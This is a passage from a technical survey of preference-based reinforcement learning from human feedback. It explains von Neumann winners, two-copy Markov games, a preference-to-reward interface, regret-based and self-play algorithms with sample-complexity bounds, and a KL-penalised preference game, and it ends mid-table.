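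An average does little for people who are always in the minority, and it may be better to stop treating everyone as one population. The preference function depends on the prompt or situation $x$, and Dudík and colleagues allow $x$ to include information about the user. If $x$ shows that a user belongs to the 49% who like $y_4$ best, and the judges for that situation come from the same group, $y_4$ becomes the Condorcet winner there and the policy always gives it. This requires a system to know something about its users and to collect comparisons from people like them. When two groups ask a question in the same words and the system can't tell them apart, the larger group still decides the answer.

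## Turning preference learning into a game between two copies of the task

A von Neumann winner exists, but finding one in a task of several steps is difficult because the matrix that Dudík and colleagues use, with one row and one column per policy, would be far too large. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps already has $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, policies that take one fixed action in each state at each step. Wang and colleagues avoid the matrix by reducing the problem to one for which methods already exist, a game in which two players act in separate copies of the same task.

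### Building the game

Take a Markov decision process without rewards, and let $f_h(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ leads to state $s'$. Make two copies and give each player control of one. The combined state is a pair $(s^{(1)}, s^{(2)})$, and both players act at the same time. The result is a Markov game, which extends the decision process to several players whose joint actions determine the next state. Here the transitions factorise:

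$$f_h\big(s'^{(1)}, s'^{(2)} \mid s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}\big) = f_h\big(s'^{(1)}\mid s^{(1)},a^{(1)}\big)\, f_h\big(s'^{(2)}\mid s^{(2)},a^{(2)}\big).$$

If the first player's action leads to a certain state in their copy with probability 0.8, and the second player's action leads to a certain state in theirs with probability 0.5, both happen with probability 0.4. Neither player can influence the other's copy. A Markov game with this property is called factored and independent.

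The copies meet only in the payoff. After $H$ steps the first player has produced a trajectory $\xi$ and the second a trajectory $\xi'$. The first player then receives $P(\xi \succ \xi')$, the probability that a judge prefers $\xi$, and the second receives $1 - P(\xi \succ \xi')$. (Wang and colleagues write the trajectories as $\tau$ and $\tau'$ and the payoff as $M[\tau,\tau']$.)

There is one more rule. Each player must choose actions using only the states and actions so far in that player's own copy. Let $U(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's expected payoff. A restricted Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ that obey this rule and satisfy

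$$U(\pi, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; U(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \;\le\; U(\pi_1^*,\pi)$$

for every other policy $\pi$ that obeys it. Neither player can gain by switching to another policy of the permitted kind.

### Why an equilibrium gives a von Neumann winner

Proposition 11 of Wang and colleagues (Proposition 10 in the conference version) states that if $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ is a restricted Nash equilibrium of this game, then both $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are von Neumann winners in the original task.

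The players may use exactly the policies of the original task, which can base each action on the whole history of a single run and on nothing else.

The expected payoff is also the preference between the two policies. Because the copies run independently, the probability of a pair of trajectories is the product of their separate probabilities, and

$$U(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \sum_{\xi,\xi'} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_1}(\xi)\,\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_2}(\xi')\,P(\xi\succ\xi') = P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2).$$

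For a language model, both copies start from the same prompt, and the sum is averaged over prompts.

Either player could copy the other, so the payoff at equilibrium is exactly 1/2, as in any preference game. The right-hand inequality in the definition then gives $P(\pi_1^*\succ\pi)\ge 1/2$ for every $\pi$. The left-hand inequality gives $P(\pi\succ\pi_2^*)\le 1/2$, so $P(\pi_2^*\succ\pi)\ge 1/2$ by antisymmetry.

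Wang and colleagues present the result as immediate, but their proposition starts from two policies that may differ, and they define a winner as a policy that forms an equilibrium with itself. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) supply the missing step in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Antisymmetry implies that if $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ is an equilibrium, so is $(\pi_2^*,\pi_1^*)$. In a zero-sum game, pairing the first player's strategy from one equilibrium with the second player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so $(\pi_1^*,\pi_1^*)$ and $(\pi_2^*,\pi_2^*)$ are equilibria too.

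An approximate equilibrium is enough in practice. If a pair has duality gap $\epsilon$, each of its policies is a $2\epsilon$-approximate winner. The best reply to $\pi_2$ wins at least half the time, so the pair's gap is at least $1/2 - \min_\pi P(\pi_1\succ\pi)$, which is half the gap of $\pi_1$ paired with itself. If the pair's gap is 0.02, no opponent beats either policy more than 52% of the time.

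Each player needs the whole history of its own copy. Suppose a run consists of two letters chosen from A, B and C, and the state does not record the first letter. Judges prefer matching pairs to all others, and among the matching pairs they prefer AA to BB, BB to CC and CC to AA, all by the same margin. The von Neumann winner picks the first letter at random and then repeats it. A policy without memory can match every time only by always choosing the same letter, and then another matching pair beats it.

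### Why neither player may look at the other copy

In an ordinary Markov game, each player sees the combined state and can react to it. This causes a problem in, for example, a two-step version of rock-paper-scissors. Each player may choose a move at the first step or wait until the second. Ninety per cent of judges look only at the moves and prefer the winning one. The other ten per cent prefer whichever player chose sooner. Judges who see no difference pick at random.

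In the original task, the von Neumann winner immediately chooses a random move. It wins half the time against any policy that also chooses immediately, and $0.9\times 0.5 + 0.1 = 55\%$ of the time against any policy that waits.

When each player can see both copies, waiting becomes the stronger strategy. A player who waits can see the opponent choose rock and answer with paper, which wins 90% of the time. If both wait, each can pick at random and win half the time. A player who chooses immediately against an opponent following this plan wins only 10% of the time, so in every equilibrium both players always wait.

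The original task has no opponent's move to see, so that plan is not a policy for it. A designer could keep the part that still applies, waiting and then picking at random, but this policy loses 55% of its comparisons with the one that picks at random immediately. Solving the unrestricted game would therefore produce a worse policy than one available in the original task.

The restriction rules out the usual method for Markov games, which works backwards from the last step and solves a small matrix game at each combined state, because the resulting strategies depend on both copies. The restricted game is a partially observable Markov game, in which players cannot see the full state, and such games are harder to solve in general.

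The restriction also changes how a learner should value an action midway through a run. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) calculates this value by continuing the learner's run from its current state but always starting the opponent's run from the beginning. The value of rock after waiting is therefore its average win rate over everything the opponent might do in a full run, regardless of the move the opponent has actually made.

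### Judging whole runs or single steps

Wang and colleagues allow preferences to depend on two whole trajectories in any way. Lang and colleagues let judges compare only the final states, which in a conversation contain the whole dialogue. They argue that judging single turns can mislead. For example, a judge comparing a direct answer with a request for more details can't tell which is better without seeing how the conversation continues.

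Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, use the same two-copy structure but collect a preference after every step and add up the win rates. They do this because feedback at each step shows the learner which steps of an argument were right or wrong.

A payoff based on finished conversations can favour a different policy from one that sums judgements over turns. Suppose a conversation has two turns, and judges prefer a clarifying question to a direct answer 20% of the time after the first turn. After the second turn, they prefer the conversation with the question 70% of the time. The payoff based on finished conversations therefore favours asking, but the summed payoff favours answering directly, which scores $0.8+0.3=1.1$ against $0.2+0.7=0.9$ for asking. The equilibrium of the summed game is then a von Neumann winner for the sum of the judgements, but not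 for the finished conversation.

### When a reward lies behind the preferences

If a reward function determines the preferences, Wang and colleagues need only one copy and one learner. The learner can be an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate component, the preference-to-reward interface, supplies it with rewards:

1. Before training, the interface runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory $\xi_0$ as a baseline.
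2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\xi$, the interface consults its confidence set, which contains the candidate reward functions that still fit the answers so far. If they all agree on $r(\xi) - r(\xi_0)$ to within $2\epsilon_0$, it returns the value from any of them, without asking a judge.
3. Otherwise it asks for $m$ comparisons between $\xi$ and $\xi_0$. It returns the reward gap $\hat r$ for which the predicted win rate $\sigma(\hat r)$ is closest to the observed one.
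4. It then removes every candidate whose squared errors on these measured gaps add up to more than $\epsilon_0^2/4$.

With the logistic link, a trajectory that beats the baseline 75% of the time gets a reward of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. All rewards are relative to the same baseline, so the best policy does not change.

Theorem 4 gives the guarantee. Suppose an algorithm needs $C(\epsilon,\delta)$ runs to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Suppose also that it still succeeds when every reward is off by up to $g(\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon_0 = g(\epsilon)/2$ and a suitable $m$, the same algorithm connected to the interface succeeds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. It needs no additional runs, and the number of comparisons is at most of order

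$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps, and $d$ is the eluder dimension of the class of candidate rewards. Roughly, $d$ is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which each one can still come as a surprise: two candidates nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but differ on the new one. For rewards that are linear in $k$ features, $d$ is about $k$, again up to logarithmic factors.

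The proof first shows that the true reward never leaves the confidence set if the class contains it and the measured gaps are accurate. So whenever the candidates agree, their common answer is close to the truth. Whenever they disagree, the trajectory counts as a surprise, which can happen at most $d$ times. Each surprise requires $m$ comparisons, where $m$ is of order $d/(\alpha^2\epsilon_0^2)$, which gives the bound.

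Tolerating small errors is a mild requirement. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm tolerate errors of $1/C$ by replacing each reward with a coin flip between $2H$ and $-2H$ that has the same average. An error this small hardly changes the odds of each flip, and over $C$ runs it changes the probability of any sequence of flips by at most a factor of $e$, so the chance of failure at most triples.

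The method can still require many comparisons. For a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions in which judges compare single state-action pairs, the bounds are of order $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ runs and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, and the second number is usually larger. The interface reduces the number of different items that people must judge, and training for longer does not increase that number. Fitting a complete reward function before training, as in the usual RLHF pipeline, would avoid interruptions. But without good existing data, the designer would first have to explore the task thoroughly, which Wang and colleagues consider at least as hard as the reinforcement learning itself.

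The interface uses the link function to convert win rates back into rewards, so the link function must be known. Comparisons alone may not determine which action has the higher expected reward, as the earlier example with random outcomes showed. The link function's slope must also stay above zero, because where the function is nearly flat, a small error in the win rate becomes a large error in the reward. With the logistic link, mistaking a 50% win rate for 51% shifts the reward by 0.04, while mistaking 99% for 98% shifts it by 0.70.

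This dependence on the slope can make the bound very large for long tasks. If reward gaps can reach 10, the smallest logistic slope is about 0.000045, and $1/\alpha^2$ is about 490 million, compared with 16 at a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the global minimum. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses the exponential growth through the choice of what to explore.

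The two-copy game needs neither a known link function nor a minimum slope, since its payoff is the preference itself. The interface can't handle cycles. In the three-person cycle with $y_1$ as the baseline, $y_3$ gets the highest reward, $\log 2$, so the learner always gives $y_3$. With $y_2$ as the baseline, it always gives $y_1$. Each of these policies loses to some other response in two-thirds of comparisons.

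### One learner instead of two

Proposition 11 identifies the equilibrium to look for but doesn't show how to compute it, and the game seems to need two learners. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their approach, especially when there are too many states to list and the learner has to generalise between them. They leave open whether solving a standard single-player problem would be enough.

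A single problem with one fixed reward would not single out the von Neumann winner. In the three-person cycle, the winner is the even mix of the three responses, which maximises the average reward only if all three have the same reward. But then always giving $y_1$ earns the same average reward, even though that policy loses to $y_3$.

Swamy and colleagues show that one learner is enough if its reward can change between rounds. In each round, a trajectory's reward is its win rate against the current policy. If two copies of the same learning algorithm start from the same policy, then by antisymmetry both face the same reward for every option and make the same update. The same holds in every later round, so the copies never differ and a designer needs to store only one. The average of its policies over $T$ rounds is an approximate von Neumann winner, with a gap of at most twice the regret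 per round when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the policy currently gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their rewards are 0.500, 0.483 and 0.517, so the learner shifts towards $y_3$. Once $y_3$ becomes common, the reward of $y_2$ rises. When all three are equally likely, each has a reward of 1/2. This is only a partial answer to the open question, because a standard algorithm is designed for a fixed reward. If the learner moved all the way to the best response each time, it would jump from $y_1$ to $y_3$, then to $y_2$ and back to $y_1$. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies self-play to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. The paper replaces the full best response with a smaller update that stays close to the current policy.

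In their practical version, Swamy and colleagues keep a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories and reward each new trajectory with its win rate against the queue, divided equally among its steps. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on this reward. When preferences among three options formed a cycle, the method found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a learner with a fitted reward usually settled on a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with judges whose preferences were circular, so that each finishing position lost to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. During training, the robot's finishing positions moved round in full circles. Its average behaviour matched the von Neumann winner, although the policy kept changing.

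The second copy is therefore unnecessary, but a fitted reward can still cope better with noisy answers. When Swamy and colleagues randomly flipped some of the judges' answers, self-play matched the reward-based learner on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A fitted reward averages out noise over many comparisons, whereas their version of self-play used each noisy answer directly.

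## Wrapper algorithms that find the winner with high probability

An equilibrium of the two-copy game gives a von Neumann winner, but a learner usually has to find it without knowing the transitions or the preferences. Wang and colleagues give two algorithms for this. If judges look only at the final state of a run, as they might when inspecting a kitchen that a robot has cleaned, a thin wrapper around two existing learners is enough. If judges look at the whole run, the algorithm has to keep a set of models that fit the data so far. This algorithm needs few comparisons but a lot of computation.

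### Learners for changing rewards

In the game, a final state's reward is its win rate against the opponent's current policy, so it changes as the opponent learns. An adversarial Markov decision process allows for this because its rewards may differ in every episode, while its transition rule is unknown but fixed. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner chooses a policy, an adversary chooses the rewards, and the learner sees only the states it visited and the rewards it received, which is known as bandit feedback. Regret here compares the learner with the best fixed Markov policy.

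Algorithm 4 of Wang and colleagues connects two learners built for this setting. Each episode has four steps:

1. Each learner supplies a policy, and the wrapper runs it once in that learner's copy of the task.
2. A judge compares the two final states. The result $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers the first learner's state and 0 otherwise.
3. The first learner receives $y$ as the reward for its last action, and the second receives $1-y$. All earlier actions earn zero.
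4. Both learners update their policies by their own rules.

A single yes-or-no answer is a noisy estimate of a win rate, but it is correct on average, which is enough for the learners. After $K$ episodes, the wrapper outputs the average of the first learner's policies, which is run by drawing one of them at random before each run.

### From low regret to a winner

Theorem 12 gives the guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner's regret after $K$ episodes is at most $\beta K^{1-c}$, where $c$ lies between 0 and 1. If

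$$K = \left(\frac{4\beta}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/c},$$

the output is an $\epsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\pi_k$ and $\pi'_k$ be the two learners' policies in episode $k$, and let $U(\pi,\pi')$ again be the probability that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$. The two regret bounds are

$$\max_\pi \sum_k U(\pi,\pi'_k) - \sum_k U(\pi_k,\pi'_k) \le \beta K^{1-c},$$

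$$\sum_k U(\pi_k,\pi'_k) - \min_\pi \sum_k U(\pi_k,\pi) \le \beta K^{1-c}.$$

The second line has a minimum because the second learner earns $1-U$. As with the two copies of Hedge earlier, adding the lines cancels the payoffs that the learners received, and dividing by $K$ leaves the win rates against the average policies $\bar\pi$ and $\bar\pi'$:

$$\max_\pi U(\pi,\bar\pi') - \min_\pi U(\bar\pi,\pi) \le \frac{2\beta}{K^c}.$$

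The left side is the duality gap of the pair $(\bar\pi,\bar\pi')$. Pairing $\bar\pi$ with itself at most doubles the gap, so the new gap is at most $4\beta/K^c$. Setting this bound equal to $\epsilon$ gives the formula for $K$.

The probability $1-2\delta$ comes from using two regret bounds. Each fails with probability at most $\delta$, so the chance that either fails is at most $2\delta$, even if the failures are related. With $\delta = 0.025$, training succeeds at least 95% of the time.

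One step in the argument requires judges to compare only final states. A von Neumann winner must win at least half the time against every opponent, including those that remember the whole run, but the regret bounds cover only Markov opponents. Against a fixed average policy, each final state has a fixed win rate, so finding the best opponent is an ordinary reinforcement learning task with those win rates as rewards. Such a task always has an optimal policy that is Markov.

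For the same reason, a small task doesn't require storing thousands of old policies. Wang and colleagues run the average policy many times without using judges, count how often it takes each action in each state at each step, and use those frequencies to define a single Markov policy. This policy reaches each final state about as often as the average policy does, so its gap is at most $2\epsilon$ with high probability. Their lemma requires on the order of $SA/\epsilon^2$ runs for $S$ states and $A$ actions, although the proof appears to need a further factor of $H^2$.

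This averaging would fail for judges who look at whole runs. In the earlier example with two letters, where judges prefer matching pairs, averaging "always A", "always B" and "always C" gives a policy that picks the two letters independently, so they match only a third of the time.

### How many comparisons this takes

For tasks with a small number of states, Wang and colleagues use a 2019 algorithm by Chi Jin and others whose regret is of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors. This means that $c = 1/2$ and $\beta$ is about $\sqrt{S^2AH^3}$, so

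$$K \approx \frac{16\,S^2AH^3}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the number of episodes $K$ is 80 million, ignoring the constants and logarithms in the regret bound. The resulting policy would lose to any opponent at most 55% of the time. Each episode needs a new comparison, so a thousand people making 500 comparisons a day each would take 160 days. A trained preference model could supply that many comparisons, but the policy would then be a winner under the model's preferences and not necessarily under the judges'.

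The figure is an upper bound for the worst case, and an easy task may need far fewer comparisons. With a hidden reward, by contrast, the preference-to-reward interface collects no more comparisons once its candidate rewards agree, however long training continues. Algorithm 4 discards each comparison after passing the result to the learners, so it would need a new one if the same two final states came up again.

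Tasks with too many states to list need some structure. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has $d$ known features, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in those features. The wrapper's rewards meet this condition. The expected reward of the last action is the sum, over final states, of each state's win rate times the probability of reaching it. Those probabilities are linear in the features, so the sum is too.

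For this case, Wang and colleagues use a 2023 algorithm by Uri Sherman and others with regret of order $dH^2K^{6/7}$. Here $c$ is only 1/7, so the number of comparisons is of order $d^7H^{14}/\epsilon^7$, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 128. Even with two features, five steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $8 \times 10^{18}$ comparisons, too many to collect even from a preference model.

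Better regret bounds would reduce this number without any change to the wrapper. The table lists proven bounds for polynomial-time algorithms in linear MDPs and the number of comparisons each would imply.

| Year | Regret grows as | Comparisons would grow as | Effect of halving $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $K^{14/15}$ | $\epsilon^{-15}$ | × 32,768 |
| 2023 | $K^{8/9}$ | $\epsilon^{-9}$ | × 512 |
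| 2023 | $K^{6/7}$ | $\epsilon^{-7}$ | × 128 |
| 2023 | $K^{3/4}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | × 16 |
| 2026 | $K^{1/2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | × 4 |

*Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) proves the $K^{3/4}$ bound. It also achieves $\sqrt K$, the best possible growth rate, but only with an algorithm that works through an exponentially long list of policies.

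*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) removes the need for that list. It represents each policy by its average features at each step, a vector of $dH$ numbers. A policy's expected loss is linear in this vector, so the learner only has to choose a good point from the set of vectors that some policy can achieve. This set depends on the unknown transitions, so the algorithm starts with a larger set known to contain it. For each point it considers, the algorithm either finds a mixture of policies whose average features are close to that point or cuts the point out of the set.

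Their regret is of order $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$. In the example with two features and five steps, this would reduce the number of comparisons from about $10^{23}$ to about three trillion.

However, neither paper's bound fits Theorem 12, because both bound only the expected regret and the theorem requires a bound that holds with high probability. This may be a minor obstacle, since a duality gap is never negative, and so if its expected value is at most $b$, it exceeds $b/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. A more serious problem is that both papers assume an adversary who fixes all rewards before the first episode. In the game, the second learner's policy in episode 100 depends on who won the previous 99 comparisons, so the rewards depend on what the first learner did earlier. Without an extension to such rewards, the newer bounds do not establish a sample complexity of $\epsilon^{-2}$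 for the wrapper in linear tasks.

### Preferences over whole runs

When judges compare whole runs, a standard adversarial learner is unsuitable because it needs a reward for each step and competes only with Markov policies. Wang and colleagues instead adapt optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, an existing method for games in which players cannot see the full state. They give the learner a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate transition rules and a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate preference functions, and assume that each class contains the true one. The learner's confidence set consists of pairs with one candidate from each class.

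Each round of their Algorithm 5 works as follows:

1. Search all policies and all candidates in the confidence set for the combination with the highest guaranteed win rate, meaning the win rate against the policy's strongest opponent. Call the policy $\bar\pi_t$.
2. Search all opponents and all candidates for the combination in which $\bar\pi_t$ does worst.
3. Run $\bar\pi_t$ and this opponent once each, and have a judge compare the two trajectories.
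4. Run a few further policies, if the task requires them, to learn more about the transitions.
5. Keep only those candidates whose log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability they give to the data, is within a fixed threshold of the highest.

The output is the average of all the policies $\bar\pi_t$.

To see how the last step narrows the set, suppose one candidate predicts that judges prefer the first trajectory in a pair 60% of the time, another predicts 50%, and the true figure is 60%. Each comparison of that pair then increases the correct candidate's lead in log-likelihood by about 0.02 on average. With a threshold of 10, the wrong candidate drops out after about 500 comparisons. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a very large class doesn't require many more comparisons.

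Suppose the confidence set still contains the true candidate. Under that candidate, the von Neumann winner guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2, so the first search always finds a value of at least 1/2. The second search finds a value no higher than the true worst-case win rate of $\bar\pi_t$, so if it finds 0.46, for example, no opponent beats $\bar\pi_t$ more than 54% of the time.

So if the two values are close, $\bar\pi_t$ is nearly a winner. If they are far apart, two surviving candidates make different predictions about the match that step 3 is about to play, and the result helps to rule one of them out. We still need to bound how many rounds can reveal such a disagreement.

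### Counting the surprises

The eluder dimension, which also limits how often the preference-to-reward interface asks for comparisons, provides that bound. To define it exactly, take a class of functions and a sequence of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, which here are pairs of trajectories. A new input $x$ can still come as a surprise at scale $\epsilon$ if two functions $f$ and $g$ in the class satisfy

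$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2} \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |f(x)-g(x)| \ge \epsilon.$$

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs that are all surprising in this sense, at some scale no smaller than $\epsilon$.

Suppose the preference for one trajectory over another is 1/2 plus an unknown constant times a single known feature. If two candidate values of the constant give similar predictions on a comparison where the feature equals 1, their predictions are at least as close wherever the feature is smaller, so one such comparison settles almost all the others. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) state in *Human-in-the-loop* that with $d$ features the dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

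At the other extreme, a class that contains every possible preference function allows roughly one surprise per pair of trajectories, since knowing the answer for one pair doesn't help predict the others. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps has up to about 100 million trajectories, or about $5 \times 10^{15}$ pairs. The method therefore needs preferences to follow some pattern, though that pattern can include cycles.

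Chen and colleagues give a bound that again depends on the slope of the link function. For a preference that is linear in $d$ features and then passes through the link, the bound is of order $dr^2$, up to logarithms, where $r$ is the link's largest slope divided by its smallest. With the logistic link and score gaps of up to 10, $r^2$ is about 30 million. Algorithm 5 doesn't need the judges to follow a Bradley-Terry model, but if they do and some comparisons are very one-sided, the bound is very weak.

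Theorem 13 combines these pieces. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap of the output after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{\xi}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathcal M}\log(|\mathcal M|T/\delta)}{T}},$$

where $d_{\mathcal M}$ is the eluder dimension of the preference class and $\xi$ bounds the total error in predicting the transitions over all rounds. In many tasks, including those with few states and some in which the learner sees only part of the state, $\xi$ grows like $\sqrt T$. The number of rounds is then proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. For a preference class with eluder dimension 10 and a billion candidates, the preference term alone calls for about 21,000 comparisons at $\epsilon = 0.1$, before constants. Learning the transitions adds rounds of its own.

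The searches in steps 1 and 2 are hard to carry out. Each covers every surviving candidate and every policy, and the policies may depend on the full history. In the small task above, a policy must specify what to do after each of 25.6 million possible histories at the last step alone. The first search is even harder because every policy has to be scored against its own strongest opponent. Wang and colleagues give no efficient procedure for these searches, so Theorem 13 mainly shows that comparisons contain enough information to find a winner.

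### Earlier algorithms

Chen and colleagues had combined confidence sets with general preferences a year earlier. Their algorithm fits the transitions and the preference function by least squares, keeps a set of policies that could still be near-optimal, and runs the two policies in this set whose comparison is most uncertain. They assume that some policy is never beaten more than half the time. Wang and colleagues point out that this always holds because the policy may be randomised, so it does not amount to assuming a Condorcet winner.

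Chen and colleagues add up how far each policy they run falls short of a tie with this winner, and prove that the total grows only as $\sqrt K$. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for linear preferences. But a policy can tie with the winner and still be easy to beat. In the three-person cycle, always giving $y_1$ ties with the even mix, so it adds nothing to their total, yet it loses to $y_3$ two times in three. The duality gap in Theorems 12 and 13 is therefore a stricter test. According to Wang and colleagues, this algorithm is also computationally inefficient in general, even when there are few states.

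Dudík and colleagues faced the same tension between comparisons and computation in tasks of a single step. Their simplest method is a direct ancestor of Algorithm 4. Two copies of a learner called Exp4.P play each other, and one receives the result of each comparison while the other receives its negative. After $m$ comparisons, the average policy has a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{A\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}},$$

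where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. The logarithm makes this remarkably economical. For 4 actions, $10^{30}$ policies, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 29,000 comparisons suffice, before constants. But Exp4.P stores a weight for every policy, and no computer can store $10^{30}$ weights.

The other two methods avoid the list of weights by using a classification oracle, a procedure that takes a set of situations, with a loss for each action in each situation, and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Ordinary classification software does roughly this. The learner first compares randomly chosen pairs of actions and records each comparison in its own table. With 4 actions there are 16 ordered pairs, so it multiplies the observed result by 16 and enters zero for the other 15 pairs. Each table is very noisy but correct on average. Two players then compete on the collected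 tables without further comparisons.

In SparringFPL, each player adds random noise to the losses accumulated so far and calls the oracle to find the policy with the lowest total. In ProjectedGD, one player takes small steps against the other's best response and uses the oracle to return to a valid mixture of policies. Both methods need about $A^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, or 115,000 in the same example. SparringFPL makes on the order of $A^6\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\epsilon^4$ oracle calls, about 3 billion in the example, and ProjectedGD makes on the order of $A^8/\epsilon^4$, about 660 million. Both counts are polynomial and far below $10^{30}$, but each call trains a classifier on the whole dataset.

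### When one learner can replace two

Swamy and colleagues need only one learner because antisymmetry gives two identical copies the same rewards, so the copies stay identical. This argument doesn't apply directly to Algorithm 4, because its two learners see different trajectories, and one receives $y$ while the other receives $1-y$. Even learners that start out identical therefore differ after the first episode.

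The basic version of self-play assumes full feedback, meaning that in each round the learner receives the win rate of every option against its current policy. If the learner makes random choices, the two imagined copies must also use the same random numbers. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to single comparisons through importance sampling, which divides each observed result by the probability that the learner tried that option. This corrects for options the learner rarely tries.

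Self-play also gives a slightly better bound. The proof of Theorem 12 first bounds the gap between two different average policies, then doubles that bound when it pairs one of them with itself. With a single learner, the average policy is paired with itself from the start, so the gap is at most $2\beta/K^c$. When regret grows as $\sqrt K$, this reduces the required number of rounds by a factor of four.

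For tasks of several steps, Swamy and colleagues run a separate copy of Hedge at every history $\phi$. After each round, the probability of action $a$ changes according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid\phi) \propto \pi_t(a\mid\phi)\, e^{\eta A_t(\phi,a)}.$$

The advantage $A_t(\phi,a)$ measures how much better a run scores, on average, if the learner takes action $a$ after history $\phi$ instead of drawing an action from its current policy. Each run is scored against the current policy after it finishes, so judges may consider the whole run.

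With 4 actions and 5 steps, their bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 after about 7,000 rounds, regardless of the number of states. But every round uses the exact advantage at every history, and computing it requires knowing both the transitions and the preference function. The much larger figure of 80 million comparisons for Algorithm 4 suggests that most of them go towards learning about the task and the judges, although the two bounds cover different settings.

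Human judges can't respond after every update, so Swamy and colleagues also let the learner keep its policy fixed while it collects a batch of trajectory pairs for comparison, then update once. The guarantee still holds as long as the batch size grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$, or roughly 100 comparisons per batch in a run of 10,000.

Self-play converges faster when the preferences have a clear winner. Suppose one policy beats every other at least 60% of the time, and no other pair is more one-sided than 60 to 40. The gap after $T$ rounds then shrinks almost in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$, so ten times as many rounds reduce it nearly tenfold instead of about threefold. This bound is proportional to the number of policies, so it is informative for a short list of options but not for $10^{30}$ policies.

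All these guarantees apply to an average of many policies. Swamy and colleagues note that a different learner, optimistic mirror descent, can make the current policy converge as well. It updates the policy using the latest reward as a forecast of the next one, which damps the circling that ordinary updates produce when preferences form a cycle.

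## Adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

A von Neumann winner can be very different from the model that training started with, and nothing in the game so far prevents this. In ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy $\mu$. Munos and colleagues add the same penalty to the preference game:

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

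A player's penalised preference falls as its own policy moves away from $\mu$ and rises as the opponent's does. Suppose judges prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7, and $\mu$ gives each of them half the time. A policy that always gives A beats $\mu$ 60% of the time, and its KL divergence from $\mu$ is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\tau = 0.1$ its penalised preference over $\mu$ is about 0.53, which is higher than the 1/2 a player gets by staying at $\mu$. At $\tau = 1$ it is about −0.09, so staying at $\mu$ is better.

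Swapping the two policies turns $P_\tau$ into $1 - P_\tau$, so the game is still constant-sum with value 1/2. In earlier game-playing research, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) analyses a similar two-player game in which each player has a separate reference policy and penalty weight.

### Reasons for the penalty

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A trained preference model tends to be most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which often come from $\mu$, so a policy that moves far away may win only by exploiting the model's errors. A developer may also trust $\mu$ and want any new policy to stay close to it. The first reason holds only if the data come from $\mu$ or something like it, since otherwise staying near $\mu$ doesn't keep the policy near the data.

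Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, also stress that the preference model is only locally accurate, and they give two more reasons for the penalty. Judges may be unrepresentative or make mistakes, and the penalty keeps the policy random, as a language model's output normally is. The penalty can't correct a judge's mistake, but it limits how far the policy follows it. A von Neumann winner randomises only where this protects it from losing, whereas the penalty leaves some probability on every response that $\mu$ might give, including responses that most judges dislike.

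The two groups write the same game in different symbols:

| | Munos and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
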